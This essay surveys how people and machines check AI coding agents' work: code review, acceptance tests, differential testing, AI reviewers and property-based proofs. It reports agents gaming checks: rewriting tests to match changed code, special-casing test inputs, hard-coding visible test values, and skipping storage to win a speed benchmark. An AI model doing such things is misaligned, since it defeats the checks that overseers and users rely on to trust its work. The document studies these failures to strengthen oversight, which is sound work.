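Much of the writing about the growing burden is therefore opinion. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, distinguishes two demands that AI assistance places on people. The first is oversight burden, the total effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what the AI produces. The second is cognitive overload, the mental strain of evaluating and filtering many suggestions. Garousi argues that AI saves time overall only if it saves more time in producing code than people spend checking that code.

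The distinction is useful, but the evidence behind it is thin. Garousi draws on eight sources found in summer 2025, seven of them blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners, and the graph of burden against productivity is an illustration that isn't based on measurements. Garousi also groups reading, testing and repairing together as oversight burden, so it can't show whether effort is moving from one to another. One of the practitioners says the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it, which would mean more reading rather than less.

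The EEG recordings by Schutz and colleagues lend some support to the idea of overload. Their measure of cognitive load, which compares brain activity at the front and back of the head, was higher when participants used the agent than when they used the chat assistant. The study had so few participants that this is only a first indication, but it is a reason to doubt that checking the running application is restful.

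InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes, which concludes that the main bottleneck has moved to debugging, understanding code and maintenance. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells AI-supported tools for finding the causes of faults, so it benefits from this result. Even if the result is correct, all three activities require people to read code.

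Weiss writes in *AI accelerates code, but delays tests* that testing, debugging and verification took about half of the time in conventional software development. If this is right, any increase in that work for each change would add substantial time, but the figure predates coding agents and doesn't separate testing from debugging and verification. The claim that people spend more hours testing because of coding agents is plausible, but the evidence so far is testimony.

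### What running reveals and what reading reveals

Even without knowing the hours, one can compare what the two checks are able to find. A fault on the website of Anthropic's chatbot Claude shows what testing can catch. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, describes what happened when a paying customer opened the page:

1. The page displayed the text box.
2. The customer started typing while the page was still loading information about the subscription.
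3. About a second later, this information arrived.
4. The page reset the text box, and the customer's words disappeared.

According to Orosz, this happened to every paying customer on every visit. He complained publicly, the complaint attracted attention, and the fault was gone three days later. He infers that nobody at Anthropic had tested the page, though somebody may have noticed the fault without reporting it. About 80% of the company's code came from Claude Code at the time, but Orosz doesn't establish that an agent caused this fault or that the text box had worked before, so it may not have been a regression.

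Anyone who opened the page with a paid account and typed before it finished loading would have seen the problem. An automated test that waits before typing would have passed, and a screenshot would have shown an ordinary empty text box. So finding even an obvious fault can depend on using the program the way a customer does.

This fault would have been harder to find by reading the code. A reviewer would have had to realize that the subscription information arrives late and that its arrival rebuilds the text box, and the code for these two steps may be in different files. Reviewers of Chromium OS tended to miss similar faults because they show up only when the code runs.

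For other faults, reading has the advantage. The invoicing program provides examples of both:

| Problem | Running the program | Reading the change |
|---|---|---|
| The "Save" button does nothing | Visible on the first click | Easy to miss if the cause is in another file |
| The total is 0.01 too low | Visible only with the right invoice and a known total | Visible in a few lines to someone who knows the tax rule |
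| A customer can open other customers' invoices | Visible only if the tester tries to do it | A missing permission check may stand out |
| Invoices dated February 29 fail | Visible only if the tester chooses that date | The faulty date rule may stand out |
| The tax rule now exists in three places | Invisible while all three agree | Visible if the reader knows the rest of the code |
| The agent changed a test to expect 3.56 instead of 3.57 | Invisible | Visible as one changed line |

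Running a program shows what it does on the paths a tester tries. The tester can find a problem without knowing what causes it, including one that no reader of the code would have predicted. But a program has far more possible states than anyone can try, and a clean result applies only to the ones tested. Someone reading the code can consider conditions that nobody has set up, but has to work out in their head what the code will do.

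Testing also becomes less efficient when people stop reading the code. Someone who has read the invoice change knows that the agent rewrote how the total is calculated, and can go straight to invoices with several lines. Without reading it, they would have to test more features to have the same chance of finding the fault.

### What oversight loses if people stop reading

The most serious loss from reading less code is the chance to find behavior that appears only under conditions a tester wouldn't think of. Attackers look for such conditions, so a program can work perfectly for its owner and still let an attacker see everyone's invoices. Weiss says that test runs can't show teams problems such as security flaws, weak structure and technical debt, and that security audits and code reviews therefore remain necessary.

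Reading code can also reveal that an agent has tampered with the tests. Osmani (2026) warns in *Agentic Code Review* that agents sometimes change what a program does and then rewrite the tests to match, and he advises people to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. In *ImpossibleBench*, some agents wrote code that returned a special answer only for the test's own input. This was visible in the code, but someone who tried the program with that input would have seen the expected answer.

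People who don't read the code may also understand it less. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), students built a website with either an agent or a chatbot and then had to extend it. Those with the agent completed more of the original requirements, but they understood their code less and were less able to extend it. The experiment compared two ways of producing code, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reading it, but it suggests that a team can have a working program that no member is prepared to repair when the agent fails.

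Code review never reliably caught all these problems, however. Studies of Mozilla and other open-source projects suggest that reading code is a mediocre way to find faults but a much better way to keep code well organized. A team that stops reading its code loses both benefits, but the loss of organization takes longer to detect because users don't notice tangled code until it slows repairs or leads to new faults.

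### Practitioners who welcome the shift, and those who don't

Osmani is glad that the work has changed. He writes that having a person read every line "is over" because agents produce too much code. He considers deciding what to trust the most valuable skill in programming. He uses AI to sort incoming pull requests and spends his own time on the risky ones. He thinks how much people should read depends on what happens if the software breaks. A developer with no users can let machines do almost all the reviewing, but a payment system needs a person who knows it and takes responsibility for each change.

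Osmani's most extreme example is Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who produces around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start and uses an automated check on the results. Osmani thinks this is reasonable for someone who works alone, but expects a team with many users to get into trouble if it copies the method. Chen reads less code, but he has moved much of his effort to planning rather than to trying the software, so he isn't clearly doing more testing.

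The former test manager at Unmitigated Risk also says that AI is turning developers back into testers, but these testers would decide which properties the software must have, how it might fail and what evidence would be convincing, rather than click through an application. Machines would run most of the checks. The essay argues that much of the value now lies in this skilled work. But time spent specifying tests isn't part of the human testing burden, so the burden could shrink even if every developer became this kind of tester.

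Kent Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review!*, is less happy about the change. He agrees that no colleague has time to review everything he now produces with AI, and he admits that long before agents arrived, people approved changes without really reading them. He still wants review to check that the code does what he intended and to keep its structure from becoming so tangled that neither he nor the AI can change it safely. Trying the program helps only with the first of these. He uses an automated reviewer, whose maker sponsored the post, and calls it better than nothing, but he would rather program with another person who argues with him and explains things he hadn't thought of.

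*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which people judge selected evidence about a change instead of trying to inspect everything. This evidence would include which requirements the change meets, what the agent assumed and where it was uncertain. Agents would keep monitoring the software after release, so acceptance would remain provisional. This would save people a lot of reading, but they would depend on the agent to report its own assumptions. In the cleo case, the agent wrongly assumed that there was no earlier behavior to preserve and did not treat this as uncertain.

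## What an outside check achieves, and how much of it machines can do

An agent that doesn't notice a wrong assumption can't report it, so the check has to come from outside the agent. Cuadron and Gupta measured how much it helps to tell an agent that its work has failed. They used the hidden tests of BOBA-Bench in place of a person who tries the software after every request.

### One message and one repair

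If a request left any test for the new or earlier features failing, the agent received a message that verification had failed and that it should fix the code. The message did not say what was wrong. The agent had one attempt at a repair, in a fresh conversation, before the next request arrived. Across the ten models, the average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. Five of the models show how much the effect varied:

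| Model | Completed, no message | Completed, with message | Chains with a regression, no message | Chains with a regression, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |

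The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could be due to chance.

The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the fresh conversation, in which the agent has to work out how the code fits together before it can fix it. Nobody checked a repair until the agent had also submitted its work on the next request, so any fault the repair introduced could carry over.

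The hidden tests recheck every feature they cover after every request, which is more thorough than most people would be. Someone who tried only the new feature would send the "verification failed" message less often, and the agent would gain less from it. But a person can usually give the agent more detail than that message does.

### What the agent needs to hear

Cuadron and Gupta also compared the bare message with one that named the failing tests, and with repeating the bare message after each failed repair. The agents stayed in the conversation in which they had made the mistake. The table gives the share of silent misses they repaired:

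| Feedback | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare message, once | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Names of the failing tests, once | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Bare message, up to three times | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| Bare message, up to eight times | 53.9% | 58.7% |

Telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message, which didn't name them. After the fourth round, each further repetition added less than 3 points. The difference was larger in fresh conversations, where Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures when it knew which tests had failed and 16.8% when it didn't. Repeating the bare message four times raised the lower figure only to 28.8%. But repairs with named tests broke something else more often, in 12.0% of cases compared with 7.2%, because the agent changed more code.

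A test's name may identify little more than the affected feature. The owner of the invoicing program could be more specific and report that three items at 0.99 should cost 3.57 but now cost 3.56. Cuadron and Gupta didn't test reports like this, but their results suggest the extra detail is worth providing.

A checker can also reject correct work. To measure the harm, Cuadron and Gupta ran 100 chains in which they rejected correct submissions at random. In continuing conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44% of these chains without feedback and 60% with accurate feedback. It still completed 58% when one in ten correct submissions was rejected, but only 47% when half were. A single false rejection did little harm, because about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the work passing its tests.

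False alarms did more damage in fresh conversations, where the agent had to look for a nonexistent fault in code it had no record of writing. When one in ten correct submissions drew a false alarm, 3.5% to 11.4% of the unnecessary repairs broke a passing test, depending on the model. When half of its correct submissions drew a false alarm, Opus 5.5 had a regression in 44% of chains, compared with 28% under accurate feedback and 20% with no feedback. A machine that replaces the person therefore has to reliably accept correct work as well as find faults.

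### Checking before the next request

The timing of the check matters because agents build on what they have just written. In the continuing conversations, agents failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, depending on the model, but 23% to 31% of the time when the repair had not worked. Agents may have repaired the easier misses, so the repair may not explain the whole difference. Still, failure rates were no higher after a successful repair than after a request the agent had got right the first time.

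A late check also leaves more changes to search through. If the owner looks at a three-line invoice right after the request for discount codes, only one change can have altered the total. Twenty requests later, any of twenty changes could be the cause, and a tax report or a refund feature may already rely on the wrong total. Cuadron and Gupta recommend trying a feature before asking for anything that builds on it. They did not run chains with a single check at the end, so the size of the advantage of checking early is unknown.

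Checking after every request requires twenty rounds of testing per chain instead of one. Few people would keep this up, which is the main reason to automate it.

### AI reviewers

The simplest replacement is a second model that receives the request and the finished code, and accepts or rejects the work. Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. They then had every model judge all 2,180 implementations. The reviewers could run the code and write tests, but weren't told which model had written the code. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

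The models failed in two different ways. The Claude models, the GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted nearly everything, while OpenAI's models rejected correct work about as readily as wrong work:

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

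Half of the implementations in this experiment were wrong, but only about 9% of agents' submissions on BOBA-Bench are. Out of 100 typical submissions, Opus 5.5 would catch about 2 of the 9 wrong ones and reject 7 correct ones. GPT-6 Astra would catch 5 wrong ones and reject 53 correct ones. That false-alarm rate is higher than the one that cancelled most of the benefit of feedback.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports better but still weak results on a different task. Three Claude models reviewed 90 bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. All the fixes had passed the usual benchmark tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong fixes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. Opus 5.5 accepted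 67% of the wrong fixes at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. Its reviews cost 4 to 12 cents each.

These fixes may have been easier to judge than the BOBA-Bench requests, because Django is famous and Opus 5.5 could often reproduce the developers' own fix from the bug report alone. However, reviews that relied on a remembered fix accepted 71% of the wrong fixes, compared with 46% for the others, so remembering did not clearly help. The labels are also uncertain, because for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the bug report may not require the behavior that the stricter test checks. The reviewers may have been right to accept some of these. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose coding tool uses this kind of review, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviews look bad.

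Shen and colleagues calculate that if one fix in six is wrong, as in the public results for Django, accepting only the fixes that Opus 5.5 approves at high effort would raise the share of correct fixes from 83% to 91%. The filter is useful at 12 cents, but one in eleven accepted changes would still be wrong. In most of its rejections, Opus 5.5 also identified the actual defect, and such feedback helps an agent repair it.

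Commercial products do not seem far ahead. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) turned known bugs into pull requests and found that the strongest AI reviewers detected about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%.

Reviewers judge code changes much better when they have solid evidence, such as test results. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked six fairly weak models to review changes written by the stronger GPT-5.4. In one case, the agent had to make Django reject any value other than true or false for a setting. Its check accepted the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to True. The change was in the right place and came with its own test, so a reader could easily have approved it. When the reviewers also saw the results of the official hidden tests, five of the six caught more defects and raised fewer false alarms, and two judged all 122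 changes correctly.

Those test results almost reveal the answer, and a real project doesn't have them, so Guo and colleagues tried an automatic substitute. It looked for errors the change had introduced and generated new tests, keeping only those that failed on the old code. Reviewers with this evidence caught 76% to 80% of the defects but rejected two thirds of the correct changes. Most of the false rejections came when the automatic checks were inconclusive and the model had to decide on its own. The reviewers' main limitation is a lack of evidence, which a larger model did not reliably make up for.

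One way to produce evidence is to make the reviewer propose a repair and then test it. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), reviewers rejected 8.6% of correct programs with a filter of this kind, instead of 12.5% without it. The programs were short and the filter used hidden tests, so it would probably help less with changes to a large codebase.

An AI reviewer of the invoicing program would see the discount codes and the new calculation of the total. It could notice that the program now rounds the tax once, but the request doesn't say how to round. A lenient reviewer would probably accept the change because the discount codes work, while a strict one might reject it for some other reason, and the agent would then try to fix code that wasn't causing the problem.

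### Running the tests a change could affect

Running the project's existing tests after each change requires no judgment. But in a large project the full suite can take hours, and an agent that runs only the tests next to the code it edited may miss a break elsewhere. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes a tool that gives the agent a list of the tests its change might break.

The tool reads the project and records which functions call each other, which files import others and which tests use which code. It then lists, for each file, the tests that a change could affect, including tests that reach the changed code through up to three other functions. The agent looks up the files it has changed, runs the listed tests and fixes any failures before submitting.

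On 100 bug-fixing tasks with a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, the agent broke 6.08% of previously passing tests without the tool and 1.82% with it. Most of this improvement came from two tasks, which accounted for 402 of the 562 tests broken without the tool. With the tool, the agent broke 12 tests in one of these tasks and submitted nothing for the other. In the remaining tasks, the number of broken tests fell only from 160 to 143. The share of submitted changes that broke at least one test rose from 30.2% to 33.3%, because the agent submitted fewer changes but about as many of them caused a regression.

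When Alonso and colleagues told the agent to write tests before the code but did not tell it which existing tests to run, it broke 9.94% of the tests, more than it did with no instructions. The model was small and had a short context window, so stronger agents may respond differently.

Selecting tests saves time, but it can't find anything that the full suite would miss. In the invoicing program, the tool would correctly list the tests of the total, but if those tests cover only one-line and two-line invoices at 0.99, they all pass. Selection also saves little time on small programs like those in BOBA-Bench, where agents usually ran the whole visible suite before submitting wrong work.

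### Acceptance tests that the agent never sees

An acceptance test checks whether the software does what the customer asked for. If someone other than the coding agent writes the test from the requirement and hides it from the agent, the agent can't copy its own mistake into the test or tailor its code to pass it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites evidence that this separation matters. Leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests on large programming tasks but failed withheld tests of how the parts worked together. Some of the failing programs had the visible test inputs hard-coded.

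An agent can also write acceptance tests. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, a separate agent writes the test cases from the game's description before any game is built. When the game is finished, a test program simulates the player's input in a browser and reads the game's internal state to check its rules, collisions and controls. The test program runs on a copy of the game and must not change how the game works.

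Turning such a description into a runnable test partly undoes the separation. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) describes an industrial system that first turns a customer's requirement into a scenario, for example that an invoice for three items at 0.99 should total 3.57. It then turns the scenario into a script that operates the page, which requires access to the page. This access is harmless if the script uses the page only to find where the total appears, but if it also takes the expected amount from the page, it will record 3.56 instead of 3.57.

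The test writer can also misread the requirement. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites. Claude Fable 5's suites accepted correct code most often, but they rejected only 13% of the wrong implementations. GLM-5.2's suites rejected 84% of the wrong implementations, but also most of the correct ones. These rejection rates come from only 7 to 20 projects per model, but the suites split into lenient and strict, as the reviews did.

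An acceptance test for the discount codes would miss the rounding fault. Only a test for an earlier requirement would catch it, and only if the owner had once stated that the program rounds tax on every line. To catch regressions, a team therefore has to keep its old acceptance tests and run all of them after every request.

Keeping every test secret has a drawback, because agents on BOBA-Bench did better when they could see the tests for existing features. It would be sensible to let the agent read and run those tests but not edit them, and to withhold a second set for the final check.

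### Comparing the old program with the new one

The program's earlier version can also serve as the test oracle, because a machine can run both versions on the same inputs and report where the results diverge. The hard part is finding inputs that make them diverge.

Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, use a language model for this. Their tool proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It identifies the functions that a pull request changed.
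2. It traces which functions call them until it reaches one that an ordinary user of the software can call.
3. A language model writes tests that start from there.
4. The tool runs the tests on both versions and measures which of the changed lines they reached, counting lines removed from the old version as well as lines added to the new one.
5. It shows the model the lines that the tests missed and asks for more tests, until they cover everything or stop improving.

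The tool counts the two versions as different if their outputs differ, if only one stops with an error, or if both stop with different kinds of error. It reruns every test, discards those with unstable results, and ignores details such as timestamps.

DiffTestGen found a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from popular Python projects. In the rest, either the change had no visible effect or the tests missed it, and it's impossible to tell which from the result alone. The pull requests changed at most three program files each, so larger rewrites by agents may be harder to cover.

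The developers presumably intended most of these differences, since people usually change a program to make it behave differently. Somebody still has to pick out the accidental ones. *Testora* (2025) gives this job to a language model, which compares each difference with the developers' description of the pull request. It found 19 real problems, at an average of 12.3 minutes of computing time and $0.003 per pull request. Hu and colleagues combined the two tools and detected regressions that the best earlier methods had missed. Both results cover only the faults that were found, so they don't show how many regressions such a system would miss.

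This method suits the invoicing program well. If the tool tries an invoice with three items at 0.99 and no discount code, the old version returns 3.57 and the new one 3.56. The request was about discount codes, and this invoice doesn't use one, so a model can reasonably classify the difference as accidental. The decision would be harder if the owner had asked the agent to simplify how the program calculates totals. Then only someone who knows what the owner wants could say whether the missing 0.01 is acceptable.

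The comparison can't find faults in a new feature, because the old program has nothing to compare it with. It also treats the old version as the standard. If the fault goes unnoticed once, both versions return 3.56 after the next request and the tool reports nothing. If an agent later restores the correct total, the tool will flag the change. A team can reduce this risk by comparing each version with the last one a person accepted, but the list of intended differences then grows with every request.

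### Agents that use the program

Some faults are visible only on the screen. An agent that can take screenshots, click and type can look for them the way a person would. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents 105 tasks, built from websites, games, mobile apps and systems for running online services, in which an agent can read and edit the code and also operate the running program. In one game, a bug changes the counter from 0/2 to 2/2 when the player picks up a single item. The agent can play the game until this happens, find the cause in the code, repair it and play again.

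Protected tests then check whether the fault is gone, whether designated older features still work, and whether the agent changed only what it was allowed to change. They cover older features because a careless repair can easily damage them. In another task, clearing a date field should remove the chosen date, but typing an invalid date should keep the previous one. A repair that removes the date in both cases fixes the reported fault but creates a regression.

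Every task in CUA-SWE tells the agent what to repair or build, so the score doesn't measure how often an agent would notice an unreported regression, which is the harder part of a tester's job. It also doesn't measure how often an agent would report a fault that isn't there, and such false alarms can do damage. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) studied agents that build websites using automated test feedback. In the best case, the feedback raised accuracy by 23.7 points to 91.5%. In other runs, wrong verdicts led the developing agent to make unnecessary repairs, working features appeared to alternate between passing and failing, and the agent used up its feedback allowance before reaching the real defects.

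An agent that used the invoicing program would quickly find a dead button or a missing menu. Like a person, it would have trouble telling whether a total of 3.56 was wrong, because the number looks plausible. But it could do more repetitive checking than a person would tolerate, such as creating a hundred invoices after every request and recalculating the tax on each, if someone had told it the rounding rule. Clicking through the pages is a slow way to do this, though, and a test that calls the calculation directly would do the same check in a fraction of a second.

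### Properties and proofs

An ordinary test compares one result with one expected answer. A property-based test takes a rule that should hold for every input and tries hundreds of random inputs to find one that breaks it. This helps with the oracle problem because nobody has to work out the right answer for each input.

For the invoicing program, a suitable rule is that one invoice with several lines must cost as much as the same lines on separate invoices:

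total(line 1, line 2, …, line n) = total(line 1) + total(line 2) + … + total(line n)

If the program rounds the tax on each line, the total of a combined invoice always equals the sum of separate invoices for the same lines. If it rounds the tax once, on the sum, the totals often differ. At 20% tax, three items at 0.99 cost 3.56 on one invoice and 3 × 1.19 = 3.57 on separate ones. Two items can be enough to cause a difference. Two items at 0.12 carry 0.024 of tax each, which rounds to 0.02, so they cost 0.28 on separate invoices. On one invoice the tax is 0.048, which rounds to 0.05, and the total is 0.29.

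At a tax rate of 20%, the rounding depends only on the last digit of each price. If all last digits are equally common, 24% of random two-line invoices reveal the fault. The chance that none of 20 such invoices reveals it is 0.76^20, or about 0.4%. The hand-picked tests did not expose the fault because they used only items at 0.99, whereas random prices include other last digits.

But someone has to choose the rule, and a wrong rule is as harmful as a wrong expected result. A business that rounds once per invoice would legitimately break this rule. A fixed discount of 5.00 per invoice would also break it, so the test should generate invoices without discount codes. An agent that writes the rule after rewriting the calculation may choose one that suits the new code.

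A formal proof establishes that the rule holds for all possible inputs, including untested ones. An agent can write the proof, and a small program can check each step, so nobody needs to trust the agent. Guo and colleagues trace this approach to proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which code from an untrusted source comes with a proof that the recipient's computer verifies. For the invoice, the agent would have to prove that the total always equals the sum of the separately rounded lines, which it could not do for the faulty version.

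A proof covers only the rule someone wrote down, so it wouldn't show that the "Save" button has stopped working or that a picture is hiding the total. Properties and proofs work best for calculations, access rights and data formats, where a short rule describes many cases.

### How independent the checker is

A second check helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. Two reviewers who each miss 45% of faults will together miss about 20% if their misses are independent, but still 45% if they always miss the same faults. Most of the machine checks above use a language model at some step, often the one that wrote the code.

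Models reviewing code accept more of their own mistakes than of other models' mistakes. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, OpenAI's three models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. The reviewers didn't know which model had written the code, so this is unlikely to be favoritism. A model that misunderstood a request when writing code will probably misunderstand it again during review.

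Asking the same model to check the work again adds little. When Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 repeat 20 reviews, it reached the same verdict every time. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent went over its own changes a second time without running tests, and the number of solved tasks rose from 380 to 385 out of 470. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which studies AI reviewers of hardware designs, recommends combining different models instead of asking one repeatedly.

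Different models are not fully independent either. All ten models tested on BOBA-Bench failed to complete the same 44 chains. In *TestSuiteBench*, the combined test suites of three models caught only 5 points more faults than the best single model's suite.

A checker that works in a separate conversation doesn't read the coding agent's confident summary, and protecting the checker's tests stops the coding agent from rewriting them to fit its code. But Tao and colleagues, whose system separates the two agents in this way, point out that both can still misread the same request. If the request leaves out the rounding rule, any checker that relies only on the request will lack it too.

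The previous version of the program provides information that depends on neither the request nor the model's reading of it. Running it shows that three items at 0.99 used to cost 3.57, even if nobody wrote the rule down. A team could compare the old and new versions after every request, let a model filter out the differences that the request explains, and show a person the rest. After the request for discount codes, the owner might only have to decide whether an invoice for three items without a discount should now total 3.56. That would take seconds, while finding the invoice by hand could have taken an afternoon.

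## Whether human testing will limit the oversight of AI-written software

Comparing the old and new versions of a program can leave its owner with only a quick decision to make, one that takes seconds. But someone has to make each of these decisions, and agents keep producing more changes. This leads to the prediction that testing by people will limit how fast a team can responsibly accept agents' work.

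The prediction concerns only the testing that machines can't take over. Suppose a team has H hours a day for testing, each change needs T hours of behavioral testing, and people have to do a share p of it. The most changes the team can accept in a day is then:

H / (p × T)

If people have 8 hours a day for testing, each change needs 2 hours of testing, and people do half of that testing, they can handle at most 8 changes a day. If they do only 5% of it, the limit rises to 80. Human testing sets the pace only if this limit is lower than the number of changes the agents can produce and the number that review, deployment and every other step can handle. People's testing hours can therefore grow a lot without human testing setting the pace.

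### What the arithmetic shows

The numbers in this part are illustrations, not measurements. Brooks's rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* gave one third of a project's time to planning, one sixth to coding and one half to testing. If a share s of the time disappears, the project runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast:

- coding takes no time: 1/(1 − 1/6) = 1.2 times as fast
- testing takes half as long: 1/(1 − 1/4) = 1.33 times as fast
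- everything except testing takes no time: 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2 times as fast

By this rule, halving the testing would help more than eliminating the coding. But the half that Brooks assigns to testing includes fixing the faults found, and his estimate dates from when computer time was scarce. Machines now do much of the testing and fixing, so the factor of 2 isn't an upper limit for today's teams.

Retesting old features is a separate problem because the work grows with the number of changes. If a program has 40 features and a person can check each one in 3 minutes, a full round takes 2 hours. A team that makes 10 changes a day and does a full round after each one needs 20 hours of testing a day.

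The team could instead do one round at the end of the day, which takes only 2 hours. If each change has an independent chance q of breaking something, the chance that a batch of n changes contains a break is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Chance of a break per change | Changes in the batch | Chance that the batch contains a break |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 40% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 1% | 50 | 39% |

If the agents become five times as reliable and the team gives them five times as much work, the team can expect as many breaks as before. Agents on BOBA-Bench broke something in an average of 2.5% of requests. At that rate, a batch of 10 requests would contain at least one break 22% of the time.

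Finding the change that caused a fault in a batch is fairly quick. An owner who sees a wrong invoice total in the evening can try the version from midday, then keep halving the remaining changes. This takes at most 4 checks for 10 changes and 6 for 50. The repair may be harder, because other changes may already depend on the fault.

### Three gaps between passing a check and working software

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, make the most detailed case that people will remain necessary. They describe a loop in which an agent revises a program until an evaluator accepts it. The evaluator can be a test suite, a code review or a formal proof. It checks the program against written requirements, under a model of the environment, which here means the conditions that the team assumes the program will run in. A program can pass and still be unacceptable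 because of any of three gaps:

| Gap | What it separates | Example in the invoicing program | Can a proof close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | What the owner wants and what the requirements state | Nobody wrote down that the program must round tax on every line | No |
| Model gap | The real conditions and the assumed ones | The team assumes prices with two decimals, but a supplier's price list has three | No |
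| Evaluation gap | What the requirements demand and what the evaluator enforces | The rounding rule is written down, but the tests use only one-line and two-line invoices | Yes |

A proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every case that the assumptions allow. But it certifies 3.56 if the written rule calls for a single rounding, and it doesn't cover prices with three decimals if the assumptions exclude them.

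An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. It made the store six times as fast by not saving the values at all. Its version still passed every correctness test because the benchmark used predictable values, which the program could regenerate when asked. The failure involved both of the gaps that a proof leaves open. Nobody had written down that a store must keep what its users put in, and real users' values aren't predictable. Anyone who had saved a sentence and tried to read it back would have noticed the problem.

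Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed for software in an open, changing world. They make an exception for narrow cases, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. The circuit has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and nobody disputes the right answer to each. Even then, the certificate covers only the sums and not, for example, how hot the circuit gets.

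### Does a person have to decide?

The argument for human judgment is that people can often judge a concrete result more easily than state the rule behind it, and that they change their minds when they see what a program does. For example, an owner may not realize that large refunds need approval until an agent has paid out the first four-figure one. Krentsel and colleagues consider replacing the owner with a model trained on the owner's past decisions, but such a model could match every past decision and still get a new case wrong.

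This establishes that a machine can't guarantee to decide as the owner would, but neither can a hired tester, so the argument doesn't show that people are better testers than machines. The owner differs from both in having the authority to decide whether the business accepts a total of 3.56. A more capable model doesn't change that, although the owner can delegate routine decisions.

Exercising this authority needn't take many hours, because the owner has to settle the rounding rule only once and a machine can then enforce it after every change. The owner has to make another decision only when a new question comes up, whereas the hours of manual retesting depend on the number of changes multiplied by the number of features. Krentsel and colleagues suggest having agents look for cases where plausible readings of the requirements give different results, and ask people about those cases.

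Some human work would still remain. Somebody or something has to find the question before the owner can answer it, and the rounding question comes up only if someone tries a suitable invoice. Krentsel and colleagues expect each further gap to take more effort to find as agents learn to handle the common ones. Recorded answers also go out of date or contradict each other, as happened with the expert systems of earlier decades, whose hand-written rules became hard to maintain. Keeping the answers current and consistent is work on requirements, though, and doesn't add to the human testing burden.

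The paper presents an argument and a research agenda, and does not measure hours of human work. It names a second bottleneck, realistic evaluation, which can be slow and expensive even when no person takes part. The paper makes a strong case that human judgment will limit oversight, but a weaker one that hands-on testing will, because testing is only one way people exercise that judgment.

### Fewer regressions, cheaper checks and samples

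Falling regression rates are a reason to doubt the prediction. On BOBA-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 broke something in about half as many chains as a model released four months earlier. Agents are also becoming more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* fast improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research, which are also getting harder to measure. Agents that can do a day's programming may also be able to do a day's testing, but each task they finish leaves more to check.

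A round of manual testing takes the same time however low the regression rate is. Checking 40 features takes 2 hours whether one of them is broken or none. The team saves time only if it tests less, and it needs evidence that this is safe. Gathering that evidence by hand takes more work as agents become more reliable, because a lower rate takes more tests to confirm. If the team fully tests 100 randomly chosen changes and finds no regressions, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. To show in the same way that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 changes without a regression. At 2 hours each, that is 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person.

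Machine checks that need less human review could save much more time. Suppose a tool compares the old and new versions and leaves the owner three unexplained differences to judge per change, at 30 seconds each. The owner could then check ten changes in 15 minutes instead of 20 hours, or 800 changes in 20 hours. This works only if the tool finds the regressions, and researchers haven't established how many of them such tools miss.

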